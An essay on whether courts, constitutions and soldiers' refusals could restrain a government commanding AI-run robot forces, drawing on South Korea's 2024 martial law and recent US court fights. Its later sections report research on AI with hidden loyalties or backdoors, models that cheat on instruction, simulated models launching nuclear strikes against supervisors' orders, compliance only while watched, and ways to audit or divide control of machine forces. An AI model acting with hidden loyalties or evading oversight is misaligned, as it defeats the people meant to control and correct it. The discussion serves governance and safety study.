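This also answers part of the objection that human soldiers usually obey. They do, and Beijing shows how much harm they can do under orders. But a ruler has to decide before he knows whether they will obey, and if there is a 20% chance that they will refuse and he will lose everything, he has good reason not to give the order. A list of refusals therefore understates how much the possibility of refusal has prevented in places like Leipzig. South Korean soldiers in December 2024 did not refuse, but they obeyed half-heartedly, and that was also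 enough to make martial law fail. Nobody knows how large r is in the United States.

Robot armies still need people to run them today. Nearly every drone in Ukraine, for example, has an operator. Later, a robot army might need only mechanics and a few commanders. Mechanics could go on strike, but the effect would be slow. If 1% of the working robots broke down each day and nobody repaired them, about half would still be working after 69 days. The 1991 Soviet coup attempt was over in three days, and the 2016 Turkish one in a night. A strike by mechanics would take effect too late to stop a coup, though it could make the country hard to hold afterwards, until robots could do the repairs.

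Commanders are harder to do without than soldiers, because one person cannot direct a million machines in detail. But a ruler who needs 1,000 reliable commanders can choose them for loyalty and pay them well, which he can't do with a million conscripts. And when a commander refuses an order, his robots don't need to be persuaded. China's leaders replaced Xu in a day and then spent two weeks preparing the soldiers, whereas a new commander could take control of a robot division at once.

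A ruler's strongest reason to hesitate is that he has to trust the machines. Forethought describes AI that seems to serve an institution while secretly serving somebody else, such as the head of the company that built it, and thinks such loyalties could be very hard to detect. Outsiders might also hack the machines, or the AI might have goals that nobody intended. Each of these risks raises r in the formula. If the ruler thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody else controls his army, C is 30, well above 12 but still below 50.

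Human armies betray rulers too, but they seldom do it all at once, and a ruler can watch his generals for signs of doubt. Robots running the same software could all fail him at the same moment. He could reduce that risk by buying from several suppliers, so that no single company could turn the whole force against him. But he would then need several companies to cooperate, and engineers at any of them could refuse or reveal his plans.

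## How courts and constitutions bind a government

Aschenbrenner trusted law to restrain a government with the most powerful weapons, but courts have no weapons of their own. Arguing for the new American constitution in 1788, Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78* that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while judges have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". They depend on the executive even to carry out their decisions. Hamilton thought judges should be appointed for life because they would have little else to protect them. He also found their weakness reassuring, since it kept them from threatening anyone's liberty, but it is less reassuring if the executive commands a robot army.

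### From a ruling to its effect

Suppose a president sends soldiers into a city and the state sues, arguing that this is illegal. A federal trial judge who agrees can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. American courts avoid giving orders to the president personally, so the judge addresses it to the officials who would carry out his decision, such as the secretary of defence. It also binds their subordinates and anyone who knowingly helps them. Government lawyers tell the department what the order requires, commanders pass on new instructions, and the soldiers stay in their barracks. The government can appeal and ask a higher court to suspend the order in the meantime. The ruling takes effect without anyone using force, because a chain of officials accept that it settles what they may do.

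If officials disobey a court order, the judge can hold them in contempt. In civil contempt she fines or jails an official until he complies, and in criminal contempt she punishes him for what he has already done. The executive branch can obstruct both. The marshals who would make the arrest must by law carry out court orders, but they work for the Justice Department, whose head the president can fire. The same department normally prosecutes criminal contempt. If it declines, the judge can appoint a private lawyer to prosecute, but the president can pardon anyone convicted. In 2017 Trump pardoned Joe Arpaio, an Arizona sheriff who had defied an order to stop detaining people merely because he suspected they were in the country illegally.

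Courts have lost such a confrontation before. In May 1861, at the start of the Civil War, the army was holding a Maryland secessionist, John Merryman, in Fort McHenry without trial. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the fort's commander to bring Merryman to court, and the commander refused. Taney sent a marshal to arrest the commander, but the marshal could not get past the gate. Taney conceded that the marshal could never have gathered enough men to overcome the garrison, and Lincoln ignored Taney's ruling that the detention was unlawful. In 1957, when the governor of Arkansas resisted a federal court, the court prevailed because President Eisenhower sent about 1,000 paratroopers to Little Rock so that nine black students could enter a school.

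Judges have more power over a government when it needs something from them. A prosecutor can't lawfully imprison anyone for a crime without a conviction, so a court can protect a defendant by acquitting him. But this works only if the jailer releases him, and a robot jailer would do that only if somebody had built it to obey the court.

### What a ruler has to lose

Levinson (2011) argues in the Harvard Law Review that court enforcement, the usual explanation for why a constitution binds rulers, is incomplete. It leaves unexplained why rulers who would like to break the constitution don't override the courts as well.

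A government might obey its courts and constitution because the public would punish it for disobeying. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, which is hard to solve because a ruler's abuses rarely affect everyone equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler can take 3 from either of two groups. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. The victims would resist if the other group joined them, because they would lose 1 instead of 3. But the other group would lose 1 to protect someone else, so it doesn't resist, and the ruler can take the 3.

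The other group will help only if it expects to need help later. Let q be the chance that it will be the next victim. If the first group would return the favour, helping now saves the other group 3 − 1 = 2 if it is the next victim, so helping is worthwhile when 2q > 1, or q > 1/2. A ruler who expects both groups to resist won't target either one, so nobody loses anything.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as an abuse, which is hard if one of them profits from it. Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015), in *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, argue that a lasting constitution supplies focal points, meaning answers people settle on because they expect everyone else to. In this account, a ruling against the government works largely as a signal. When a court announces that the president has broken the law, his opponents all hear it at once, and each knows the others have too.

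Jacobi and her colleagues add that a constitution has to lower the stakes of politics so that ordinary people and powerful groups can accept losing. Shulman makes a similar point in *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*. He thinks democracies avoid coups because each side expects to do better by following the rules and the losers of an election don't expect the winners to mistreat them. A takeoff would raise the stakes enormously if the next election decided who commanded the robots.

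In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) considers a man who wants power and needs captains to fight for him. He can reward them only after he has won. The captains know that by then he would rather keep the money, so they won't fight unless they can force him to pay them. Myerson's solution is a court in the older sense, a gathering of the ruler's chief supporters. If he cheats one of them, the others hear about it and can bring him down together.

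In Myerson's numerical example, a ruler has an income of 90 a year and a challenger appears every five years on average. He and his challengers have 30 captains each, so he wins half the time. Fighting costs a captain 5, and each needs 2.5 a year to make it worthwhile. That comes to 75, which leaves the ruler 15 a year. Discounting the future at 5% a year and allowing for the chance that he loses, his position is worth

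15 / (0.05 + 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 100

If he stopped paying, he would keep the whole 90 until the next challenger arrived and beat him, which is worth 90 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 360. So he would cheat the captains if all they could do in response was stay at home when the challenger came. But if they could depose him immediately, cheating would leave him with nothing. To recruit 30 captains, he has to accept a court that can remove him.

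Myerson argues that a written constitution can bind a ruler who needs his supporters' trust. If he has always promised to respect it, his supporters may take a breach as a sign that he will cheat them too. Myerson notes that English common law began to develop around 1160 because Henry II needed to assure those who had fought on either side of a civil war that he would treat them equally.

### When the ruler needs neither

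Weingast and Myerson both argue that a ruler obeys limits because he would lose something by breaking them, so neither gives him a reason to obey when he would lose nothing. If robots could defeat both groups of citizens together, people could still use the constitution to judge when to resist, and they might all agree that the time had come, but the ruler would have no reason to fear them.

For Myerson's captains, the change could come before the robots replaced them entirely. If the robots obeyed only the ruler, the captains could quit but could no longer depose him. Myerson proves that a ruler in this position can credibly promise his supporters less than a share

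p × λ / (δ + λ)

of his income, where p is his chance of winning a fight, λ is the number of challengers a year and δ is the discount rate. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.25 = 40%, about half of the 83% he paid before. If a challenger came only every fifty years, the limit would be about 14%, and if none ever came it would be zero. If robots could also beat the challengers for him, he would have no need of captains at all.

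Myerson acknowledges that absolute rule is weak in his model only because he assumes that every regime eventually faces challengers and needs people to fight for it willingly. A ruler seeking a robot army would still face one obstacle, as in Forethought's coup scenario, because supporters may refuse to help someone who will soon be able to discard them. Myerson thinks that people who helped tyrants such as Stalin take power must have failed to see what was coming. People helping to build a robot army could make the same mistake.

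### Obedience without fear

Many lawyers would object that officials obey courts mainly because they think they should. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system exists only where officials accept its rules as standards for their own conduct. Tom Tyler reached a similar conclusion about ordinary people in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In his surveys of Chicago residents, belief that the law was legitimate predicted obedience better than fear of punishment did.

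Some evidence suggests that officials behave the same way. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June. He thought the decision badly wrong, but he returned the mills the same day, and the steelworkers walked out. Nicholas Parrillo's *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), a study of contempt cases against federal agencies, found that judges almost never managed to fine or jail officials, because higher courts stopped them. Agencies still tried hard to avoid being found in contempt, which Parrillo attributes to the shame it carries among officials and lawyers.

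Myerson also describes obedience without force. He imagines pairs of peasants arriving at ripe fields. If one claims the crop and the other gives way, the claimant gains r and the other gets nothing. If both claim it, they fight and each loses k. Someone whom both recognise as an authority can settle the matter by saying whose field it is, because each then expects the other to obey. Many court judgments between private citizens work like this, without police enforcing them. But giving way makes sense only because fighting brings a loss. If k is zero for the owner of a robot army, he does at least as well by claiming every field, whatever the judge says.

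Officials who obey a court usually do so both because they believe they should and because defiance would be risky, so it is hard to tell which reason matters more. Truman, for example, might have faced impeachment if he had kept the steel mills after the Supreme Court ruled against him. The difference would matter greatly in a state with robot forces, because restraint based mainly on fear of the consequences could end as soon as coercion became easy, while restraint based mainly on belief could last as long as people with that belief held the relevant jobs.

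### South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television, the first such declaration in more than four decades. His military command suspended political activity, took control of the media and allowed arrests without warrants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). The constitution lets a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members end martial law, and Yoon's opponents controlled the Assembly, so the outcome depended on whether 151 members could meet.

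Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get in. Police closed the gates, and some lawmakers climbed over the walls. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon told the special forces to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had gathered to vote. The special forces' commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that he thought the order was illegal and did not carry it out. A colonel in another unit testified that he had told reinforcements to stop at a bridge. The counterintelligence command was also trying to locate 14 people, including the Speaker, for possible arrest. It asked the deputy head of the intelligence service for help, and he testified that he gave none.

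About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. Most of the soldiers had neither refused their orders nor tried very hard to carry them out. The court concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because of "public resistance and the passive execution of duties by the military and police". Yoon could still have ignored the vote, but he had little reason to think that the army would back him, and his cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

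Removing him took four more months. Impeachment requires 200 votes, and his party blocked the first attempt by leaving the chamber. A week later 204 members voted for it, including at least a dozen from his party. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea* that this majority did not last. The Constitutional Court had only six of its nine justices at the time, and it needed six votes to remove him. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill the vacancies until the parties agreed, so the Assembly impeached Han too, and his replacement appointed two justices.

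On 3 January 2025, investigators came to arrest Yoon with a judge's warrant, but his guards turned them away after a stand-off of more than five hours. The warrant could be enforced only if the guards allowed it. When some 3,000 police returned on 15 January, most of the guards stayed out of the way, although their leaders had wanted them to resist, and Yoon surrendered.

All eight justices of South Korea's Constitutional Court voted to remove President Yoon on 4 April. They rejected his argument that martial law was a political question that courts could not review, as the Korean judge Eungi Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. They also rejected his claim that he had meant it only to warn the public about the opposition. The eight included justices appointed by conservatives, as a former journalist points out in The Boston Globe's *How S.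 Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*. Those justices ruled against a president from their own side, although his supporters had already stormed a courthouse, as I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* reports. That is good evidence that conviction matters, because following their party would have been easier. Yoon left the presidential residence a week later without having to be evicted.

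Criminal courts have since punished both the leaders of the attempt and military commanders who took part. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection and his defence minister to 30 years. The judge cited the trial of Charles I of England to explain how a head of state could rebel against his own state, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life for leading insurrection*. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence against Yoon, partly for using his guards to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In September five commanders received between nine and 18 years, The Korea Times reports in *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak received the shortest of these terms, nine years, because he had sent the troops, even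 though he refused to drag out lawmakers.

The courts have been less clear about what officials must do to stop a president. The judges at Han's trial held that, as second in command, he had a duty to prevent the declaration. The appeals court ruled that his failure to act was not a separate crime, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned part of his conviction by nine votes to three, because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help Yoon. The governing party called the ruling a "judicial insurrection", and some of its leaders threatened to impeach the chief justice, KSL reports in *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. A ruling on Yoon's appeal against his life sentence is due on 26 January 2027, according to Anews' *South Korea's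 top court overturns ex-Premier Han's 15-year prison sentence* (2026).

The Korean case fits all three explanations. The public had a clear constitutional line to defend, some of Yoon's supporters deserted him, and several officials seem to have acted out of conscience. Robots that obeyed the president, however, would have dragged out the lawmakers when he gave the order, and robot guards would have kept the gate shut in January. The impeachment, the new justices and the trials did not themselves depend on soldiers holding back, but none of them could have happened if the Assembly had been closed on the first night. The long prison sentences may make the next Korean general hesitate, but with a robot army they could deter only the person in command, and only if he thinks he might fail.

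### American courts since 2025

Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025 under a statute that lets a president call up the National Guard when he cannot enforce the law "with the regular forces". An appeals court let the deployment continue for the time being, holding that judges owed great deference to his view of the facts. In October Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked a similar deployment to Portland, Oregon, finding his description of the city "untethered to the facts". Within a day the government sent guardsmen from California instead of Oregon, so she issued a second order that covered troops from any state.

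On 23 December the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to let a deployment to Chicago go ahead while the case continued. The majority thought that "regular forces" probably meant the professional military, and that the government had not shown it could lawfully use the military to enforce the law in Illinois. On 31 December Trump said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he warned that troops might return. In Washington, D.C., where a president has more authority, an appeals court let the Guard stay.

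So judges got troops out of three cities, and nobody had to force the president to comply, but this took more than six months from the first deployment. Trump could still try the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the regular army at home in some emergencies. Courts have long deferred to presidents on such questions. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that only the president could decide whether an emergency justified calling up Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman who had failed to report for duty during the War of 1812.

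In less prominent cases, officials have often been slow to obey. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined more than 160 lawsuits in which judges had made substantive rulings, and found that the administration faced accusations of defying or evading the courts in about a third. Some of those accusations may be wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how often officials disobeyed. Better figures come from immigration detention cases. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency had violated in 74 cases since the start of the month. In February the Justice Department admitted to a judge in New Jersey that officials had violated orders more than 50 times in about 550 cases since early December.

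That is roughly one violation for every ten cases in New Jersey, so the government obeyed most of these orders. But an agency that believed it had to obey every order would not break them that often. The orders it broke were won by immigration detainees, who have very little leverage over the government because they can't vote and many have no lawyer. The administration has been much more careful to comply with Supreme Court rulings won by state governments.

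Contempt has done little to change this. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg told the government to turn round planes taking Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes landed there anyway. In April he found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt. An appeals panel threw out his finding in August, the full court let him continue in November, and the panel stopped his hearings again in December. Nine months after the flights, no official had testified about them in his courtroom, and the prisoners had already gone to Venezuela in an exchange.

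### Five ways to a stronger presidency

A president might not need to defy the courts if AI let him do much more within the law. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five ways this could happen. Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, thinks AI that exists now or will soon is capable enough for each of them.

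| Source of power | What AI would change | What American courts already allow |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | AI-enabled attacks could keep the country in a permanent state of alarm | Broad deference to presidents in a crisis |
| Enforcement | Software could detect every violation of every rule | A president must see that the laws are faithfully executed |
| Information | Officials could send every citizen tailored messages at almost no cost | The First Amendment does not limit the government's own speech |
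| National security | Secret systems could act too fast for anyone to oversee | Secrecy privileges and a refusal to judge "political questions" |
| Control of officials | A model trained on the president's views could check everyone's work | The president's authority over the executive branch |

Rozenshtein cites three cases on emergencies in which the Supreme Court deferred to a president. It upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports, Roosevelt's removal of Japanese Americans from the west coast, and Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. He concedes exceptions, such as the steel case and the rulings that let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention. Trump's use of an emergency law to impose many of his tariffs, another of Rozenshtein's examples, has since become an exception too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did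 not authorise tariffs at all. Trump turned to a different statute the same day.

These exceptions suggest that judges are more willing to tell a president what a law means than to contradict him about the facts of an emergency. (Even on the meaning of a law, the appeals court in Anthropic's case resolved an ambiguity in the government's favour.) Their reluctance to dispute the facts is a serious weakness if AI is involved, because those facts may come from a classified warning by the president's own systems. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in force, and worries that each AI emergency would leave behind surveillance tools that nobody dismantled.

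He also argues that prosecutors have always had to ignore most offences, and that Congress set harsh penalties on that assumption. Software that flagged every visa overstay would make the same laws much harsher. This is plausible, but detecting an offence is often easier than providing the detention centres, hearings and lawyers needed to act on it. When mass arrests in Minnesota led to a flood of court cases in early 2026, one government lawyer told a judge she wished he would hold her in contempt so that she could get some sleep. AI lawyers would remove the shortage of lawyers too, but a judge would still have to hear each case.

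His argument about information is the weakest of the five. He imagines an American president in 2027 burying a scandal under millions of personalised messages while social media companies hide the congressional hearings. Courts let the government speak as much as it likes, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The president's opponents would also have AI.

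The national security example is more convincing, though it may not strengthen the president. In Rozenshtein's scenario, a foreign system probes the electricity grid at 3.47 a.m., an American system counterattacks within minutes, and the president learns about it at breakfast and Congress from CNN. He uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that nobody can explain inside a secret programme. The system has made a military decision without the president or Congress. But the courts would have had just as little chance to stop it if it had been following the president's wishes.

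Whether court rulings are enforced depends most on how much control a president has over officials. No president can know what every federal employee is doing. Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. In early 2025, Rozenshtein reports, the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a chance to resign. He thinks the same technology could search every message they write for dissent. A model trained on a president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his likely preferences, including on subjects he had never considered.

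Supporters of strong presidential control think officials should follow the one person the whole country elected. Rozenshtein replies that officials' independence and slowness may be part of what prevents tyranny. Injunctions support his view, since they reach soldiers through government lawyers and commanders who accept them. If AI trained to follow the president replaced those lawyers and commanders, it might pass on an injunction only when he wanted it to.

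### Two hundred years

Aschenbrenner told Patel that American checks and balances had held for over 200 years through "crazy technological revolutions". When Patel objected that they had almost broken several times, Aschenbrenner replied that they hadn't broken the first time they were tested. Patel compared this to arguing that nuclear war must be unlikely because there hasn't been one in 80 years. He said the risk of nuclear war had been high and people had worked hard to avoid it.

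The American constitution has lasted unusually long. More than half of all national constitutions fail before they are twenty years old, according to *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that the half-life of a democratic constitution is 16 years. If the American one had faced the same risk every year, its chance of lasting the 237 years since 1789 would have been about 1 in 30,000. Countries have adopted far fewer than 30,000 constitutions, so luck is a poor explanation. Something has made the American constitution more durable than most, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument.

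But a long record without a collapse is compatible with a substantial risk of one. If the chance of collapse were 1.3% a year, or 12% a decade, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting through 237 years without one.

The American constitution has also failed once. Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that American democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. For decades the balance between slave and free states gave the South a veto over attacks on slavery, as Weingast explains in *American Civil War Project*. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved that balance as the country expanded. An attempt at another compromise failed in 1861, and the Civil War killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

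For some Americans the checks failed for much longer. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade states to deny the vote because of race, but southern states kept most black citizens from voting until 1965. In 1903 Jackson Giles, a black man from Alabama, asked the Supreme Court to order officials to register him and thousands of others. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the court had little practical power to make a whole state comply, and told him to seek relief from the state or Congress. As Hamilton had pointed out, judges depend on others to enforce their rulings, and the people Giles sued for had almost no leverage over the officials concerned.

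Watergate is an obvious example of the near failures Patel did not list. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. The uproar forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor, and when the Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his tapes in July 1974, he did so and soon resigned. In January 2021 Trump wanted Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes, and Pence refused. Aschenbrenner could rightly call both cases successes, but they depended on people in key posts who would not do as the president asked, so they don't show how the same institutions would work if machines held some of those posts.

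Much of the 200 years is also weak evidence about a government with overwhelming force. In 1860 the US Army had about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million, many of whom owned guns. The period relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument began around 1945.

Courts would have to work much faster in a takeoff than they ever have. The dispute over troops in American cities took six months to reach a Supreme Court ruling, and South Korea's Constitutional Court took 111 days to remove Yoon. If technology advanced ten times faster, six months would bring five years' worth of change, and a government could have a different army by the time the judges ruled. Shulman suggests very rapid judicial review of violations and more frequent elections during a takeoff. He expects inertia to make both hard to arrange, so legislators would have to arrange them before the takeoff began.

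## Building legal limits into machine forces

Aschenbrenner told Patel that the government could programme AI systems to follow the constitution, just as soldiers swear to defend it. A robot army would then refuse a president's order to close Congress, as a human general might. This safeguard would do little if the president could undo the programming alone, and many proposals for controlling machine forces are weakest on who can change the programming.

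### What a law-following machine would do

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes jobs, above all in government, to refuse to act illegally even when their bosses order it. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it might get their bosses into trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to keep medicine from a prisoner who was rude to a guard, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and some states are immune from such suits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the government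 to establish that an agent follows the law before giving it such a job. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the check has to cover cases where someone tells the agent to break the law.

Supporters of these limits don't want the machines to follow every law. The Constitution and laws against murder matter far more than laws against jaywalking, and a robot that stopped at every minor rule would be useless. Some dangerous acts are also currently legal. Forethought notes that building a secret loyalty into an AI system may not be a crime, so lawmakers would have to forbid it separately.

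### Whose reading of the law?

Much of the Constitution is vague, and judges disagree about it. A machine that relied on its own judgement might reach a very unusual conclusion, and every copy would then act on it at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing to have the machine predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to leave out the chance of bribing the judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, since none of these makes an act legal.

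But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. A machine ordered to carry out the disputed strikes on suspected drug boats, for instance, would have had few court rulings to guide it.

The president also has authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could make the executive use machines that sometimes reject the president's interpretation. Of their open questions, this one matters most for Patel's worry, because an army that follows the law as the president's lawyers read it would hardly restrain a president whose lawyers are compliant.

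If courts have the last word, a single trial judge might change how every government machine behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to three judges drawn at random from around the country. Hamilton thought judges were harmless because they had no force of their own, and machines that obeyed injunctions would give them some force. That risk seems worth taking. A law-following garrison at Fort McHenry would have obeyed Taney's order to hand over John Merryman, and higher courts could still have corrected the order if it was wrong.

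The machine also needs a rule for when it is unsure. Let p be the chance that an order is illegal, a the harm from refusing a lawful order, and b the harm from obeying an unlawful one. Refusing is better when p × b > (1 − p) × a, which means

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly firing on a crowd is 99 times worse than wrongly holding fire, a machine ordered to fire should refuse once the chance that the order is illegal passes 1%. For an order to guard a federal building, the two mistakes might be equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. During an invasion, wrongly refusing might be four times worse than wrongly obeying, which raises it to 80%. Human soldiers apply something closer to one high threshold to every order, because they must presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. Machines could do better by matching the threshold to the stakes. A robot might guard the building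 until a court ruled against the deployment and then leave, because a deployment, unlike a shooting, can be reversed.

All of this depends on the machine having accurate information. A soldier in Leipzig could see that the crowd was peaceful, but a robot might rely on a central system to determine that. Whoever controlled the system could get robots to attack by falsely reporting an armed uprising, which would make the attack look lawful. Forethought admits that it is unclear how AI should apply the law when people give it contradictory accounts.

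Rulers can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested or driven out many of their opponents. An army that strictly followed enacted law would then have obeyed the laws his government made. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tries to deal with this by telling the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if existing law would allow it and even if Anthropic asks. But the company that trains a model has more influence over what the model judges illegitimate than over what it judges illegal. Anthropic also says the constitution does not cover some of its specialised models.

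### Who can rewrite it

A general can replace a soldier but can't change his conscience, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain the model.

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, makes this problem worse. It directs military and intelligence agencies to write contracts so that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. This keeps suppliers from switching off a commander's weapons, but it also means that nobody outside the government could stop an abuse through the software, and it doesn't prevent officials from changing the software themselves.

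In the formula for the cost of coercion, C = F + r × L, r is the chance that the forces refuse an order. With F at 10 and L at 200, human soldiers who refuse one time in five make C equal to 50. Robots that refused illegal orders 90% of the time would raise it to 190, so a well-built machine army could protect people better than a human one. But if the ruler has a 95% chance of rewriting the software to prevent refusals before he gives the order, the chance of refusal falls to 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%, and C falls to 19.

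Even an incorruptible army would address only part of Patel's worry, because automated factories would make the state nearly self-sufficient and leave people with little to withhold from it. A government that no longer needs educated workers can close schools without breaking any law.

Two technical ideas would make these limits harder to rewrite. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model after training, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and storing copies in several places. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only certified agents. Together, these could keep a robot from running software that a court, for example, had not approved. The executive could still build a second army without these safeguards, so inspectors would have to watch the factories too.

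Aschenbrenner used nuclear weapons as his model, but their safeguards do little to restrain a president. American warheads have had electronic locks since the 1960s, and missile crews need two officers to launch. These measures protect the president's control against rogue officers, but he needs nobody's approval to order a launch.

### What tests have found

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI can reason about legal texts with some reliability. The evidence is mixed on whether it acts on that reasoning when under orders.

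In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to carry out other people's instructions in a die-rolling game and a tax-reporting game, where lying paid. When told to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the people complied, but most of the models did. Warnings reduced the cheating, and worked best when they forbade the exact act. This suggests that an instruction as general as "follow the constitution" may be a weak safeguard. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and cheating at dice is very different from firing on a crowd, so the results may not apply to machine forces.

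Models may also break orders meant to restrain them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe simulations by Xu and colleagues in which AI systems sometimes disobeyed their supervisors' commands by launching nuclear strikes. The tests covered 12 models, and better reasoning didn't solve the problem.

Testers could give a model thousands of illegal orders in advance, which no army can do with its soldiers. If the model refuses 3,000 in a row, we can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than about one in 1,000 orders of the same kind. But a real coup would probably not resemble the tests. A model might also behave well only while being watched. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "performative compliance" and doubts that developers can yet build in lasting obedience to law.

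Hidden loyalties are harder to find than openly bad behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code normally but sabotaged code when a particular cue appeared. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The company later found that it could detect these models almost perfectly from their internal activity, but warned that this might not work on models that had become deceptive in some other way.

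In another Anthropic experiment, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't see its weights or training data, failed. This supports Forethought's demand that outside auditors see the data, the training code and the record of changes to it. It also suggests that an executive could defeat an audit by restricting access.

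The result is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and nobody was trying to stop them. Forethought warns that if a single national project were far ahead of everyone else, only that project would understand the latest ways of hiding a loyalty in an AI system, and that the AI systems carrying out the audit might have the same hidden loyalty.

### Dividing control

Forethought and others propose several ways to keep one person from controlling everything. Each guards against a particular failure, and a president could remove some much more easily than others.

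| Proposal | What it guards against | Could a president remove it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company's hidden loyalty or flaw spreading through the whole force | Yes, by buying from one |
| Split command | One person directing every machine | Yes, unless a statute requires it |
| Minimum number of operators | A handful of people running an army | Yes, unless a statute requires it |
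| Approval and funding by Congress | A force that nobody else agreed to | Not lawfully, though he may find other money |
| Outside audits | Secret changes and loyalties | Often, by refusing access |
| Public access to strong AI | One group having abilities that nobody else has | Yes for models on company servers, no for copies people already have |
| AI for courts and Congress | Overseers who can't keep up | No, but he can withhold records |

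Buying robots from several suppliers would help less than it seems. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its robots. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 5%. With four independent suppliers of equal size, the chance that at least half the army is compromised falls to 1.4%, but the chance that at least a quarter is compromised rises to 19%, and a quarter could be enough for a coup. The suppliers would therefore have to watch one another's machines, as Forethought recommends. Even then, these measures would not stop a president if all four suppliers had built their robots to obey him.

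Forethought wants to split command by requiring several senior officials to approve orders, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. If five officials had to approve any armed deployment at home, and each had an even chance of refusing an illegal one, all five would approve it only about 3% of the time. But if the president could fire anyone who refused and appoint a successor with the same even chance, he would need on average only ten people to fill the five posts with officials who agreed. When Nixon wanted the Watergate special prosecutor fired, the third official he turned to did it. The approvers therefore have to be people the president can't dismiss. Judges qualify, but Congress would struggle to give its own members a veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overrule executive decisions only by passing a law.

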